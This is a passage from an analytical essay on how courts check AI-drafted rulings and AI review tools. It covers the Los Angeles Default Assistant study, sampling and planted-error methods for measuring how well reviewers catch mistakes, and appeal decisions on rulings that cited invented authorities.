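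The judge did better than the tool in Dane County, but that study made a different comparison. The tool did worse there partly because it recommended cash bail for more people. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people. A tool can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend harsh treatment for too many of them.

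The 90% figure is a concern for a court that relies on human review, because it suggests that mistaken objections could realistically outnumber useful corrections, as they did in the earlier arithmetic. It also means that the return to old habits in Kentucky is not necessarily good news, since judges' greater independence from the recommendations helps only if they know something that the tool does not.

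### From a number to a draft

The field evidence counts against the simple fear that every judge trusts the machine a little more each year. Use of the scores faded in Kentucky and apparently in Virginia. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An early version of *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) compared defendants booked just before and just after a court began using scores, and found that the scores reduced pretrial detention by 7% to 10%.

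Other findings support a narrower worry, that a recommendation can influence a judge without improving the judge's understanding of the case. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions in obvious cases where the advice contained almost no information, and Virginia's judges gave nearly identical defendants different sentences depending on which side of a cutoff they fell.

The fading is not much reason for comfort about AI drafts, because rejecting a draft takes far more work than rejecting a score. A Kentucky judge could reject a score with two words on the phone. A chambers that rejects an AI draft may have to write the ruling from the sources, which took twelve hours in the earlier example. A judge who is short of time can save effort by ignoring a score, but with a draft the easier choice is usually to accept it.

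A draft also supplies reasons, which a risk score does not. A bail judge who receives the word "moderate" still has to think of a reason for the decision, and may think of one for departing from the score. The judge in the overtime case receives nine pages explaining why the worker should lose. Someone who has just read a complete argument for one result may not look for the argument against it.

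Kentucky's judges could return to their old habits because they had set bail for years before they began receiving the recommendation. A judge who has always worked from AI drafts has no such habits to return to, and neither does an experienced judge facing an unfamiliar area of law.

Feedback may be the most important difference. When a judge follows a lenient recommendation and the released person commits a violent crime, the judge is likely to hear about it. Many of the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Such visible failures may have helped drive judges away from lenient recommendations, although neither study tested this. Judges seldom learn about mistakes in drafts this way, so they would feel little of that pressure.

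Drafts are easier to check than predictions, so the poor record of overrides in bail cases is weak evidence about a judge who rejects a draft after checking it against the case file. It is more relevant to a judge who rejects a draft because the result feels wrong.

### What agreement rates hide

Counting how often judges accept AI drafts is not a very informative way to monitor their use of AI, though courts will be tempted to do it because software can count automatically. The invented figures below illustrate the problem. Each judge receives 200 drafts. Careful judges find 90% of the faulty ones and occasionally reject a sound one by mistake. Careless judges reject ten drafts more or less at random. A ruling is wrong if the judge signs a faulty draft or rejects a sound one.

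| Judge and tool | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Agreement | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge, good tool | 10 | 9 | 1 | 95% | 2 |
| Careless judge, good tool | 10 | 1 | 9 | 95% | 18 |
| Careless judge, poor tool | 40 | 2 | 8 | 95% | 46 |
| Careful judge, poor tool | 40 | 36 | 2 | 81% | 6 |

Three of the judges have the same agreement rate, but one of them issues 23 times as many wrong rulings as another. The careful judge with the poor tool stands out for rejecting so many drafts, and a court administrator might well ask that judge to explain the rejections. A minimum number of overrides would not help, since a careless judge could meet it by rejecting more drafts at random.

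Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. The rate will fall if a vendor halves its tool's error rate, because a careful judge will then find about half as many faulty drafts, but it will also fall if the judge stops reading the drafts. Counting changed words would not help either, since software would record the sixty edits in the overtime ruling as vigorous review.

A court could learn more by copying the Dane County design. The tool would draft a ruling in every case of a certain type, but the judge would see the draft in only half of them, chosen at random, and chambers would write the others from the sources. Suppose that judges reach the draft's result 90% of the time without seeing it and 95% of the time when they do. Most of the agreement would then have nothing to do with deference. Chambers would lose the time savings in half the cases, however, and the court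 would learn only how much the drafts influence judges. The extra agreement could be an improvement, if the drafts rightly persuaded judges, or a danger, if judges had stopped checking. To tell which, the court would need to know how many drafts were faulty (the table's second column), and it can't get that from its records of what judges accepted.

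## Checking in bulk: similar cases, samples and planted errors

A court needs people to check its drafts to learn how many are faulty, and checking is hardest where thousands of nearly identical cases arrive each year. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 debt cases a year to its staff for the same review. Its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case. The average file has about 55 pages, so an attorney reading all of it would have a little over four seconds a page. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool the researchers developed with the court to help with this review.

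In a typical case, a company has bought an unpaid debt from a lender and is suing the borrower. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. If the borrower does not respond, the company asks for a default judgment, which a court can grant for that reason. No opposing lawyer looks for mistakes in the company's papers, so only the court's staff can catch them.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment after its ordinary manual review. In 4%, the court should not have granted judgment at all because of a fatal defect, such as the company having sued too late. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and in 32%, it should first have required the company to correct its papers. Given the sample size, the true share of cases with fatal defects could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. If the court grants nearly all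 of the 30,000 requests, between 600 and 2,400 people a year lose cases they should not have lost.

### What the Los Angeles tool shows

The tool, called the Default Assistant, compares the company's papers with seven requirements, most of which come from California's civil code. It does not draft a ruling. Software turns the scanned file into text and retrieves the pages most relevant to each question. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs to answer. The software searches the file for each one and discards any it cannot find, and the model writes its answer from the rest. This check should keep invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but it cannot prevent misreadings or missed pages.

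The screen shows a question, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, with the tool's answer ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation and the supporting quotations below it. Each quotation links to the page it came from, usually with the words highlighted. The reviewer then enters their own answer, and the court's attorneys and judges still make the final decision.

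To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session, which began with 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly assigned students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups answered the same list of questions, so they differed only in whether they saw the tool's recommendations. Three law student assistants had already reviewed each case separately, and their majority answer counted as correct. The comparison uses 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total, which is about half the 792 that 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce.

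The defect counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper. Some cases appear more than once because several students reviewed them.

| What the reviewer must verify | Correct without the tool | Tool alone | Correct with the tool | Defects caught, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
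| Sworn evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Sworn evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| The complaint names every later owner of the debt, with sworn evidence | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| A contract or monthly statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | No defects |
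| Someone with personal knowledge of the records has signed a sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | No defects |
| The company requests no more than its complaint asked for | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

On average, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 12.8 seconds (26%) less on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. Over seven requirements, the lower time shortens a review from nearly six minutes to a little over four. The court's attorneys already take about that long, so the court might gain more in accuracy than in time.

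Most of the gain came from fewer mistaken objections. Students wrongly rejected about 75 sound answers with the tool, compared with roughly 140 without it. They also caught 75 of the 89 defects with the tool, up from 67. The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for a single fact, such as the balance or the last payment. It helped much less with the requested amount, which takes only a short comparison to check, although students with the tool caught six more of those defects.

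### When the tool was wrong

Worledge and colleagues report that students using the tool caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the tool had judged correctly. This over-reliance occurred across requirements, though in only a few cases for each. The researchers concluded that it is hard to eliminate, even when every answer comes with linked quotations.

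Students also overruled the tool when it was right. In 204 reviews of seven requirements each, the tool gave roughly 104 wrong answers, and the students using it gave about 90. If the students corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes, fewer than 52 of their 90 wrong answers came from the tool. On the other 38 or more, the tool was right and the student either disagreed or ran out of time. Overall, the human check prevented about 14 wrong answers out of 1,428, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in the earlier arithmetic, mistaken objections can cancel out useful corrections.

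The study also suggests that a checklist and more time may help more than the AI. The court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, including six with fatal defects. Students without the AI tool caught eight of the 11 fatal defects they saw, and students with it caught nine. The students had ten minutes and an explicit list of questions, which the court's standard procedure does not include. They may also have been more willing to reject claims because they knew they were being tested. Still, a court that cannot afford an AI tool could start with the checklist.

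Two features of the design may have favoured the tool. When time ran out, the website recorded any unanswered question as "Satisfied", which would have hurt slower students more. The tool, the students and the assistants who set the correct answers also all used the same breakdown of the law into smaller questions, so none of them would have caught a defect outside those questions, such as delivery of the court papers to the wrong address.

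In a separate test of the tool alone, the researchers replaced the defendants' names with names that suggested a different race or gender, and the tool's accuracy hardly changed.

The students used the tool for one evening, so the results don't show what would happen after a thousand cases. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court. If it records how often attorneys catch the tool's mistakes in the first month and in the last, it could provide the first direct evidence on whether attention declines.

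### Systems that draft as well as check

Other courts use AI later in the process, to sort cases or write the text. In Germany, car owners brought so many claims over diesel emissions that each specialised panel at Stuttgart's higher regional court received more than 3,000 appeals, according to the state justice ministry's written answer to parliament (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2023). IBM (2024), which built the court's OLGA system, counted more than 13,000 open appeals in total. The judges had already prepared standard notices for each category of case, but sorting the appeals by hand took a lot of time.

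OLGA extracts the relevant details from the briefs and inserts them in the right places, so judges no longer have to search, copy and paste. According to a speech by the Grüne im Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2024), the Green group in the state parliament, judges can check the sorting against marked passages in the briefs. The ministry called OLGA a success because the judges found it a noticeable relief and thought the backlog would take many years to clear without it. These impressions from users, some of whom helped design the system, are good evidence that OLGA saves work, but they don't show how often it puts an appeal in the wrong category or how often a judge notices.

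The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) list OLGA as in regular use at Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. Frauke, a 2022 demonstration project in Frankfurt that has since ended, helped judges process air passengers' claims and word the judgments. A court in Erding, Bavaria, is now piloting a tool that takes data from a passenger's claim and drafts the judgment. If it relies only on the claim, the airline's defence will be missing from the draft unless the judge adds it.

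Brazil has gone further with drafting. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. A judge who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have 56 minutes for each ruling. Rio de Janeiro's state court has a tool, ASSIS, that drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings. A 2025 national resolution requires a person to review AI text before it enters a decision. Judges may not ask a generative model what they should decide.

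China's courts have programs that find similar cases, suggest outcomes and generate draft judgments. These programs are meant partly to make rulings more uniform and to limit individual judges' discretion. In some settings, a judge who disagrees with the AI must explain why in writing. Outside the courts, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. It drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it.

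| System | What the person sees | What the person can change | Who approves the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant, Los Angeles | An answer on each requirement, with links to the file | Every answer | Court attorneys and judges |
| OLGA, Stuttgart and Karlsruhe | Extracted details and marked passages in the briefs | How the case proceeds, whatever the sorting | The judges |
| ASSIS, Rio de Janeiro | A draft ruling or summary, on request | The whole draft | The judge, after a compulsory review |
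| MARIA, Brazil's Supreme Court | A draft summary or headnote for an opinion | The whole text | The justices |
| Judgment-generating programs, China | A draft, with similar cases | The result, in some settings only with written reasons | Normally the judge |
| AI arbitrator, American Arbitration Association | A draft award with reasons | The award | The human arbitrator |

Formally, a person makes the final decision in almost every row, so it is more useful to compare how much work it takes to disagree. A reviewer in Los Angeles clicks the other answer, and a Stuttgart judge can look at the marked passage. A judge in Rio who doubts a complete draft may have to rewrite it while seven or eight other rulings wait. A Chinese judge may also have to justify the disagreement in writing.

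### One paragraph in 500 rulings

Suppose 500 workers sue the storage company over unpaid overtime, and the court approves one AI-drafted paragraph about the deadline for use in all the rulings. The paragraph omits the three-year deadline, so all 500 rulings contain the same mistake. If each worker loses $3,200 because of it, as the forklift driver would have, they lose $1.6 million in total.

The court has time to check such a paragraph far more carefully than any single ruling. Two people could each spend six and a half hours on it, working independently and using the statute and the best briefs on both sides. That would take 13 hours in total, or about a minute and a half per ruling. The court should repeat the check whenever the legislature amends the statute or a higher court interprets it.

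Checking the paragraph once protects the workers only if the text stays the same. A language model that writes it anew for each ruling may reword it, and "knew" could become "should have known" in the 83rd version. The court should store the approved paragraph as fixed text and let the model fill in only the dates, amounts and names. Ordinary software can then flag any ruling where the fixed text has changed. Courts in Baden-Württemberg already use a program that finds differences between documents.

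A standard paragraph can be accurate and still not fit a particular worker's case. One worker may have been at a different warehouse, where nobody knew about the unpaid hours, and another may have signed a settlement. So somebody has to read the details of each case and decide whether the standard text fits. The German sorting systems have the same problem, because an appeal placed in the wrong category gets an accurate notice meant for somebody else.

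Checklists can spread errors in the same way. If the Los Angeles court misread one of its seven requirements, the tool would apply the misreading to all 30,000 requests. Some judges there are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. Worledge and colleagues built the tool so the court can change one requirement without rebuilding the others, but they acknowledge that software makes a court's practices harder to change.

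### How many rulings to sample

After checking the shared text, a court can draw a random sample of finished rulings and review them thoroughly. Suppose that a share *p* of all rulings is faulty and reviewers catch a share *c* of the faults. The chance of finding nothing in *n* rulings is (1 − *pc*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the court needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *pc*).

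| Share of rulings that are faulty | Sample needed if reviewers catch every fault | Sample needed if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

These figures assume that the court issues many more rulings than it samples. If it issues 500 and exactly five are faulty, a perfect reviewer needs to read only 225, because each sound ruling they read makes the next one more likely to be faulty.

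The time needed depends on the type of case. The assistants in the Los Angeles study took about 14 minutes per file, so they could review 299 debt cases in 70 hours and 498 in 117. The full citation and record check takes six and a half hours per ruling, so checking 299 rulings that need it would take 1,944 hours, nearly a year of one person's work. A small court with complex cases cannot realistically detect a 1% error rate this way, but it could look for a 5% rate by checking 59 rulings.

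Even if reviewers find no faults in a sample, many faulty rulings may remain. If perfect reviewers find nothing in 299 rulings, the error rate is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 300 faulty rulings among 30,000. If the reviewers catch only 60% of faults, the same result is compatible with a rate of nearly 1.7%. Finding one fault in 299 also leaves a wide range of possible rates, from almost zero to nearly 2%.

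A court could have two people read each sampled ruling to catch more faults. If each independently catches 60% of faults, together they catch 84%, and the sample falls from 498 rulings to 356. But reading 356 rulings twice takes 712 readings, so reading 498 rulings once takes fewer. When many rulings share a paragraph, a second reader helps more than additional rulings do. A reviewer who doesn't know about the three-year deadline will miss its absence in every ruling, while a second person may know about it.

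*From Process to Evidence* raises a more basic objection to sampling. Lawyers already use statistics to test software that sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the paper argues that statistical methods don't apply to AI-generated text, because each text is unique and a judgement about one doesn't carry over to another. The objection holds for individual rulings. Finding 299 sound rulings doesn't guarantee that the 300th is sound, and reviewers can learn little from a spring sample about a tool whose vendor replaced the model in June. But the rulings that a court issued in May are also a fixed set, and reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how many of them contain faults, provided they can recognise a fault.

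To catch omissions, reviewers of a sample should read the briefs and the statute before the ruling. The sample must also be random. If judges choose which rulings to submit, or the court reviews only rulings that are appealed, the sample will underrepresent mistakes that hurt people without lawyers.

For the 500 overtime cases, the court might spend 13 hours on the shared paragraph, 15 minutes on the particular facts of each case and an hour each on a random sample of 59 finished rulings. That comes to 197 hours, compared with 3,250 to check every ruling in full. If the court needs to save time, it should cut the 15 minutes per case last. Sampling can show whether the process works, but a worker whose ruling wasn't sampled is still entitled to a judge who considered their case.

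### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The 60% in these calculations is an assumption, but a court could measure the true figure by planting errors. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system tells screeners when they have flagged an artificial threat, and it also reports any they miss. The airport learns how often its screeners detect threats, and the screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

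In a court, somebody outside chambers could alter a few drafts before review, for instance by changing a date, misdescribing a case or deleting an exception. Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate (Wilson's method) runs from about 55% to 82%. If the same reviewers found 14 real errors in those drafts, the best estimate of the total is 20 (14 ÷ 0.7), so six probably got through. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the total could be from 17 to 26.

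This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose that 20 of the 40 were fabricated citations, of which reviewers caught 19, and the other 20 were missing exceptions, of which they caught nine. The overall rate is still 70%, but a court whose tool no longer invents cases should use the 45% rate for missing exceptions. *From Process to Evidence* describes a similar pattern in a test of citation-checking software on legal briefs with inserted errors. The programs reliably found cases that did not exist, but did not reliably find wrong page references or misdescribed content. The program that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

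A court could also directly test whether judges catch errors as reliably in the hundredth draft as in the first, by planting errors early and late in a long series of drafts and comparing the catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, it would need about 93 planted errors in each period. That is feasible for a large court but not for a single judge's chambers. With four planted errors per judge, a court would learn almost nothing about any individual judge.

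Planting errors can also change how well reviewers check. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of drafts and the court plants errors in another 4%, reviewers meet errors five times as often as they would otherwise, and may well pay more attention as a result. This helps while the planting continues, but the rate at which they catch planted errors would then overstate how well they check without planting.

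It is unclear whether any court has tested its own judges with planted errors. The errors inserted in the legal briefs were used to test software. The Los Angeles study planted no errors, but it came close to such a test because the researchers knew the correct answers and could count how often students accepted the tool's mistakes.

### Keeping a planted error away from the parties

Planting errors is riskier in courts than in airport screening. The artificial bomb exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. A planted error in a live draft could end up in a signed ruling, or reach the public docket before anyone reviews it, as the early drafts in New Jersey and Mississippi did.

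The safest method is to use closed cases. A court could mix drafts based on old files into a reviewer's queue, with the names and dates changed, and discard them afterwards. No party is waiting for the result, so a missed error harms nobody. But each test takes time that could have gone to a real case, and reviewers may recognise the old cases.

If a court does use live cases, it should alter only a copy, in a system that cannot send anything to the docket. A person outside chambers should keep a list of every change. The software should block signatures until the review ends, then reveal the errors immediately. It should also compare the final ruling with the list, in case the ruling contains a planted sentence.

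A planted false fact may still influence a judge after it is removed. A judge who has read that the payroll manager denied everything may go on doubting the worker, even after learning that somebody made up the denial. Courts should therefore not plant false facts in live drafts, and should keep urgent matters such as custody and detention out of the programme. A wrong page number in a citation is much less likely to influence the outcome.

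Judges may object that secret tests are deceptive and give administrators power over them. The court can easily meet the first objection by announcing the programme in advance without revealing which drafts contain errors. The second is more serious, especially since some Chinese systems exist partly to supervise judges. A court could give individual results only to the judge concerned and publish only the figure for the whole court. This would make it harder to deal with a judge who misses nearly every planted error, but more judges would probably agree to take part.

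### What review times and edit logs can show

Computers can record how long a draft was open, which documents the reviewer opened and which words changed. These logs take almost no effort to collect and can show some failures with near certainty. If a judge signed a nine-page ruling 40 seconds after first opening it, and had no printed copy, the judge did not read it. Nobody can have checked page 41 of the transcript if nobody in chambers opened it.

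Longer times show much less about whether a judge checked the draft. A draft may be open for an hour while the judge is at lunch, and a judge who already knows the briefs may need only ten minutes. A fall in review time doesn't necessarily mean worse checking either. The students with the Los Angeles tool were 26% faster and made fewer mistakes.

Edit logs are more informative if they separate changes of substance from changes of style. Replacing "two years" with "three years" matters more than adding fifty commas. A court could count how often reviewers change the result, a finding of fact or a legal test. But a low count, like a high agreement rate, could mean either that the drafts are sound or that reviewers are missing errors.

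Logs become more useful when a court combines them with planted errors. Suppose reviewers who spend at least 20 minutes on a draft catch 75% of planted errors, and those who spend less than five minutes catch 20%. The court would then have reason to look into very short reviews, though the difference might partly reflect who the faster reviewers are or which cases they receive. It should not make 20 minutes a target, because a judge can meet it by leaving the document open.

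## Recording AI use and correcting errors after the ruling

Even with sampling and planted errors, some mistakes will reach signed rulings. They are most likely to be found by someone working for the losing side. That person needs a copy of the ruling, a legal database, enough legal knowledge to see what is missing, and usually the money to appeal before a deadline.

Between June 2025 and July 2026, courts in Georgia, Quebec, Johannesburg and New Delhi reviewed decisions that cited invented authorities. In all four cases, the losing side had spotted the invented authorities. The judges disagreed about what was legally wrong with such a decision, so they also disagreed about whether the losing side should get a new decision.

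### Three decisions with invented authorities

*Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), decided by the Court of Appeals of Georgia, began with a divorce in which the wife took no part. Her husband filed for it in April 2022 and served her by publication, meaning through a public notice instead of papers handed to her. The trial court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 the wife, who had moved to Texas, asked to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

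The order appeared to be one proposed by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, Lynch ignored the point in her brief and added more false citations. Of the brief's 15 citations, 11 were invented or irrelevant, including an invented case cited to support a request for legal fees.

Nobody had supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law, but they held that the two fictitious cases in its order rebutted the presumption. Since they could not meaningfully review the order, they vacated it and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. They did not ask whether a judge using real cases would also have refused to reopen the divorce. They fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum, but made no finding about "who (or what)"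 had put the fictitious cases in the order.

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a ruling by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen by the parties. Osman, a care provider in Montreal, claimed about $1.2 million for 23 months when it had beds available but wasn't paid. The contract gave it 90 days to send written notice of a dispute, but the notice went out nearly three years after the health authority refused to pay. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

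The award rested on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four authorities do not exist. The reference numbers given for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. Osman and its trade association noticed and asked the court to set the award aside.

A Quebec court cannot set aside an arbitration award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. It can if the arbitrator departed from the agreed procedure. Judge Martin Sheehan held that the parties had agreed to a decision by the arbitrator they had picked. An arbitrator may use research assistants and AI tools but may not hand over the decision. Because every authority behind the award was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.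 According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award drafted with AI before.

The inference from false citations to delegation is weaker than the judge made it sound. An arbitrator could decide a case alone, write the reasons, and then ask a tool to add supporting authorities without checking them. The footnotes would look the same. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) describes the delegation as a failure to verify the AI's legal reasoning, which is easier to prove and also covers the arbitrator who added the footnotes last. Sheehan quoted an earlier appeal ruling that people with judicial duties often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. This is a good reason to treat failure to verify as a serious fault too, because someone who never opens a real case loses that chance to discover the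 error.

Sheehan found that the breach had probably had a significant effect on the result, because a more thorough look at the case law might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. But earlier in the same judgment he had cited a genuine appeal decision that enforced a 120-day notice clause in a building contract, which made the arbitrator's conclusion at least defensible. Another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, so a new one could reasonably reach either conclusion.

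In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge (a practising lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) ruled against him and ordered that the children stay at their school while he sought a further appeal. Shortly before the hearing on the order keeping the children there, the father's lawyers filed a list of 11 errors in the judgment supporting it. The mother's lawyers accepted the list, although it hurt their case, and a law librarian confirmed it.

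Most of the errors concerned real cases. Some had the wrong reference, and others came with a quotation taken partly from a different judgment. The acting judge also cited a case that does not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. In some places, the judgment wrongly stated that the mother's junior lawyer had supplied the references.

Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order in a few lines and declined to discuss AI. They thought that moving the children during the school year would harm them and that the father could afford the fees. The third, Judge Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* citation but made no finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer. Opperman then decided the question again using real law, upheld the order, and announced that the acting judge would be referred to the regulator of the legal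 profession.

### Four views of the fault

The Supreme Court of India has taken the strictest position. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), it reviewed an insolvency tribunal's order that relied on six precedents. Three do not exist, and the other three are real cases to which the tribunal attributed invented paragraphs. The bank, which had won before the tribunal, swore that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court held that a decision based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material did not affect the outcome. It set aside the tribunal's order, expressed no opinion on who should win, and asked for a new decision, preferably within two weeks.

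By contrast, according to Supreme Today's *When AI Fakes Fooled a Court*, India's Andhra Pradesh High Court had confirmed in January that all four precedents in a trial court's order were fabricated, but upheld the order because it was right on the merits.

These courts differed on whether the fault lay in the false authority, the delegation, the lack of reasons that a higher court can review, or the wrong result, if there is one. The table applies each view to two situations that none of the courts faced.

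| View of the fault | A carefully considered ruling with one unimportant invented case | A correct AI draft that the judge signed without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Any invented precedent voids the decision (India's Supreme Court) | Set aside | Stands |
| The decision-maker must not delegate (Quebec) | Probably stands | A breach, if anyone can prove it |
| The reasons must allow review (Georgia) | Probably stands, if the other reasons are sufficient | Stands |
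| The order must be right (the Johannesburg majority) | Stands | Stands |

Signing an unread draft is wrong only under the view based on delegation, and that view would rarely help detect one. Sheehan relied on the false citations to prove delegation, and a flawless draft has none. He also noted that an ordinary appeal court, unlike a court reviewing an arbitration, might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. Opperman would have found a violation of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing if a machine had been the true decision-maker, but had no evidence that it was. As drafting tools improve, it will become harder to tell from these tests whether judges read what they sign.

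Under India's simple rule, a court doesn't have to guess what the tribunal would have done with real cases, and judges have a strong reason to look up every citation. But the rule burdens people who did nothing wrong. The bank must argue its case again because of precedents it never cited. In Johannesburg, the same rule would have reopened, in the middle of the school year, the question of where two children went to school, although three judges thought the answer was clear. The rule is also hard to apply to errors like most of those on the Johannesburg list, since a tired person can copy a wrong reference number without AI.

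Opperman's approach seems the best of these where the appeal court has the papers it needs. False authorities are a good reason to stop presuming that the judge considered the case properly, as Georgia's judges held. If the appeal court can decide the matter again on real law, it should, because that gives the losing side a proper decision without restarting the case. If it can't, because there is no transcript or the law forbids it to judge the merits, a new hearing is the only fair remedy. Reassigning the case, as the Fifth Circuit did in Mississippi, makes sense when the parties can no longer trust the first judge to start afresh.

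### Mistakes that nobody reports

The losing sides in all four cases had the means to go to a higher court, but many people don't. The Georgia wife lost the original divorce case without taking part in it, and most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond. The winning side has little reason to look for flaws in the ruling. People who represent themselves may not have access to a citator or know that one exists.

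The wife in Georgia could have caught the two false cases before the judge signed, because the other side had already cited them in a filing. In Quebec, India and Johannesburg, nobody traced the false authorities to the parties' papers, so the losing side first saw them in the decision, and correcting them then required a formal challenge. Opperman considered a judge's fabrications worse than a lawyer's because no opponent scrutinises a judge's authorities before they take effect.

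A false precedent that gets past the first court may well get past an appeal too. In the Indian case, the appeal tribunal listed all six precedents in its own ruling and confirmed the decision. The Supreme Court set both rulings aside 22 months after the first order. It observed that courts implicitly trust lawyers about precedents and described having to verify each one as a hardship.

Even fewer people read unpublished orders. A journalist or law professor can notice an invented case in a public ruling, as Mississippi Today did, but a short order in a family case may reach only the two parties and their lawyers.

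Faults in the argument, such as the missing exception in the forklift ruling, are harder to notice than any false citation. Suppose the court sends the same faulty paragraph to 500 workers, 200 of whom have lawyers, and a quarter of those lawyers spot the missing exception and appeal in time. The court then corrects 50 rulings, and the other 450 workers lose a total of $1.44 million.

### What the count of AI errors leaves out

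The largest collection of AI errors in court is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not consider invented material a major problem overall.

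Part of the decline may come from a delay in finding cases. Vaquill, a legal data company, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. The database has grown by 150 since then, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions are older decisions. The third-quarter figure will probably rise further.

Very few of the entries concern judges. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The remaining cases, about 20 or just over 1%, include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. The number involving judges could be somewhat higher, because Vaquill counted entries marked with both a lawyer and a judge under lawyers.

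This small share is weak evidence that judges make few such mistakes. Charlotin includes a case only when a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing. A lawyer's false citation can enter the database as soon as the judge in the case writes about it, but a judge's false citation usually enters only after someone challenges the ruling and a second court chooses to mention the cause. If Opperman had joined the other two judges in Johannesburg, the published decision would have contained one sentence about errors "possibly caused by a misapplication of AI" and no list of them.

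The database also can't show how often AI-assisted work goes wrong, since nobody knows how many filings and rulings used AI without incident. Charlotin warns that the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. It is likely to be least complete for omitted exceptions and faulty inferences, which a higher court would normally correct as ordinary legal errors without asking what produced them. As tools invent fewer cases, the count could keep falling even if these other mistakes remain as common.

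### Should judges tell the parties?

Courts have been quicker to demand openness from lawyers than from judges. Eleven days after the Georgia decision, a trial judge in Atlanta issued the Superior Court of Fulton County's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. It applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. A colleague adopted a similar order in July 2026. Including proposed orders is sensible, because the false cases in *Shahid* reached the judge's signature through one. But a certificate from the person who made the mistake doesn't replace looking up the cases. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered such a rule for its whole region and declined to adopt it.

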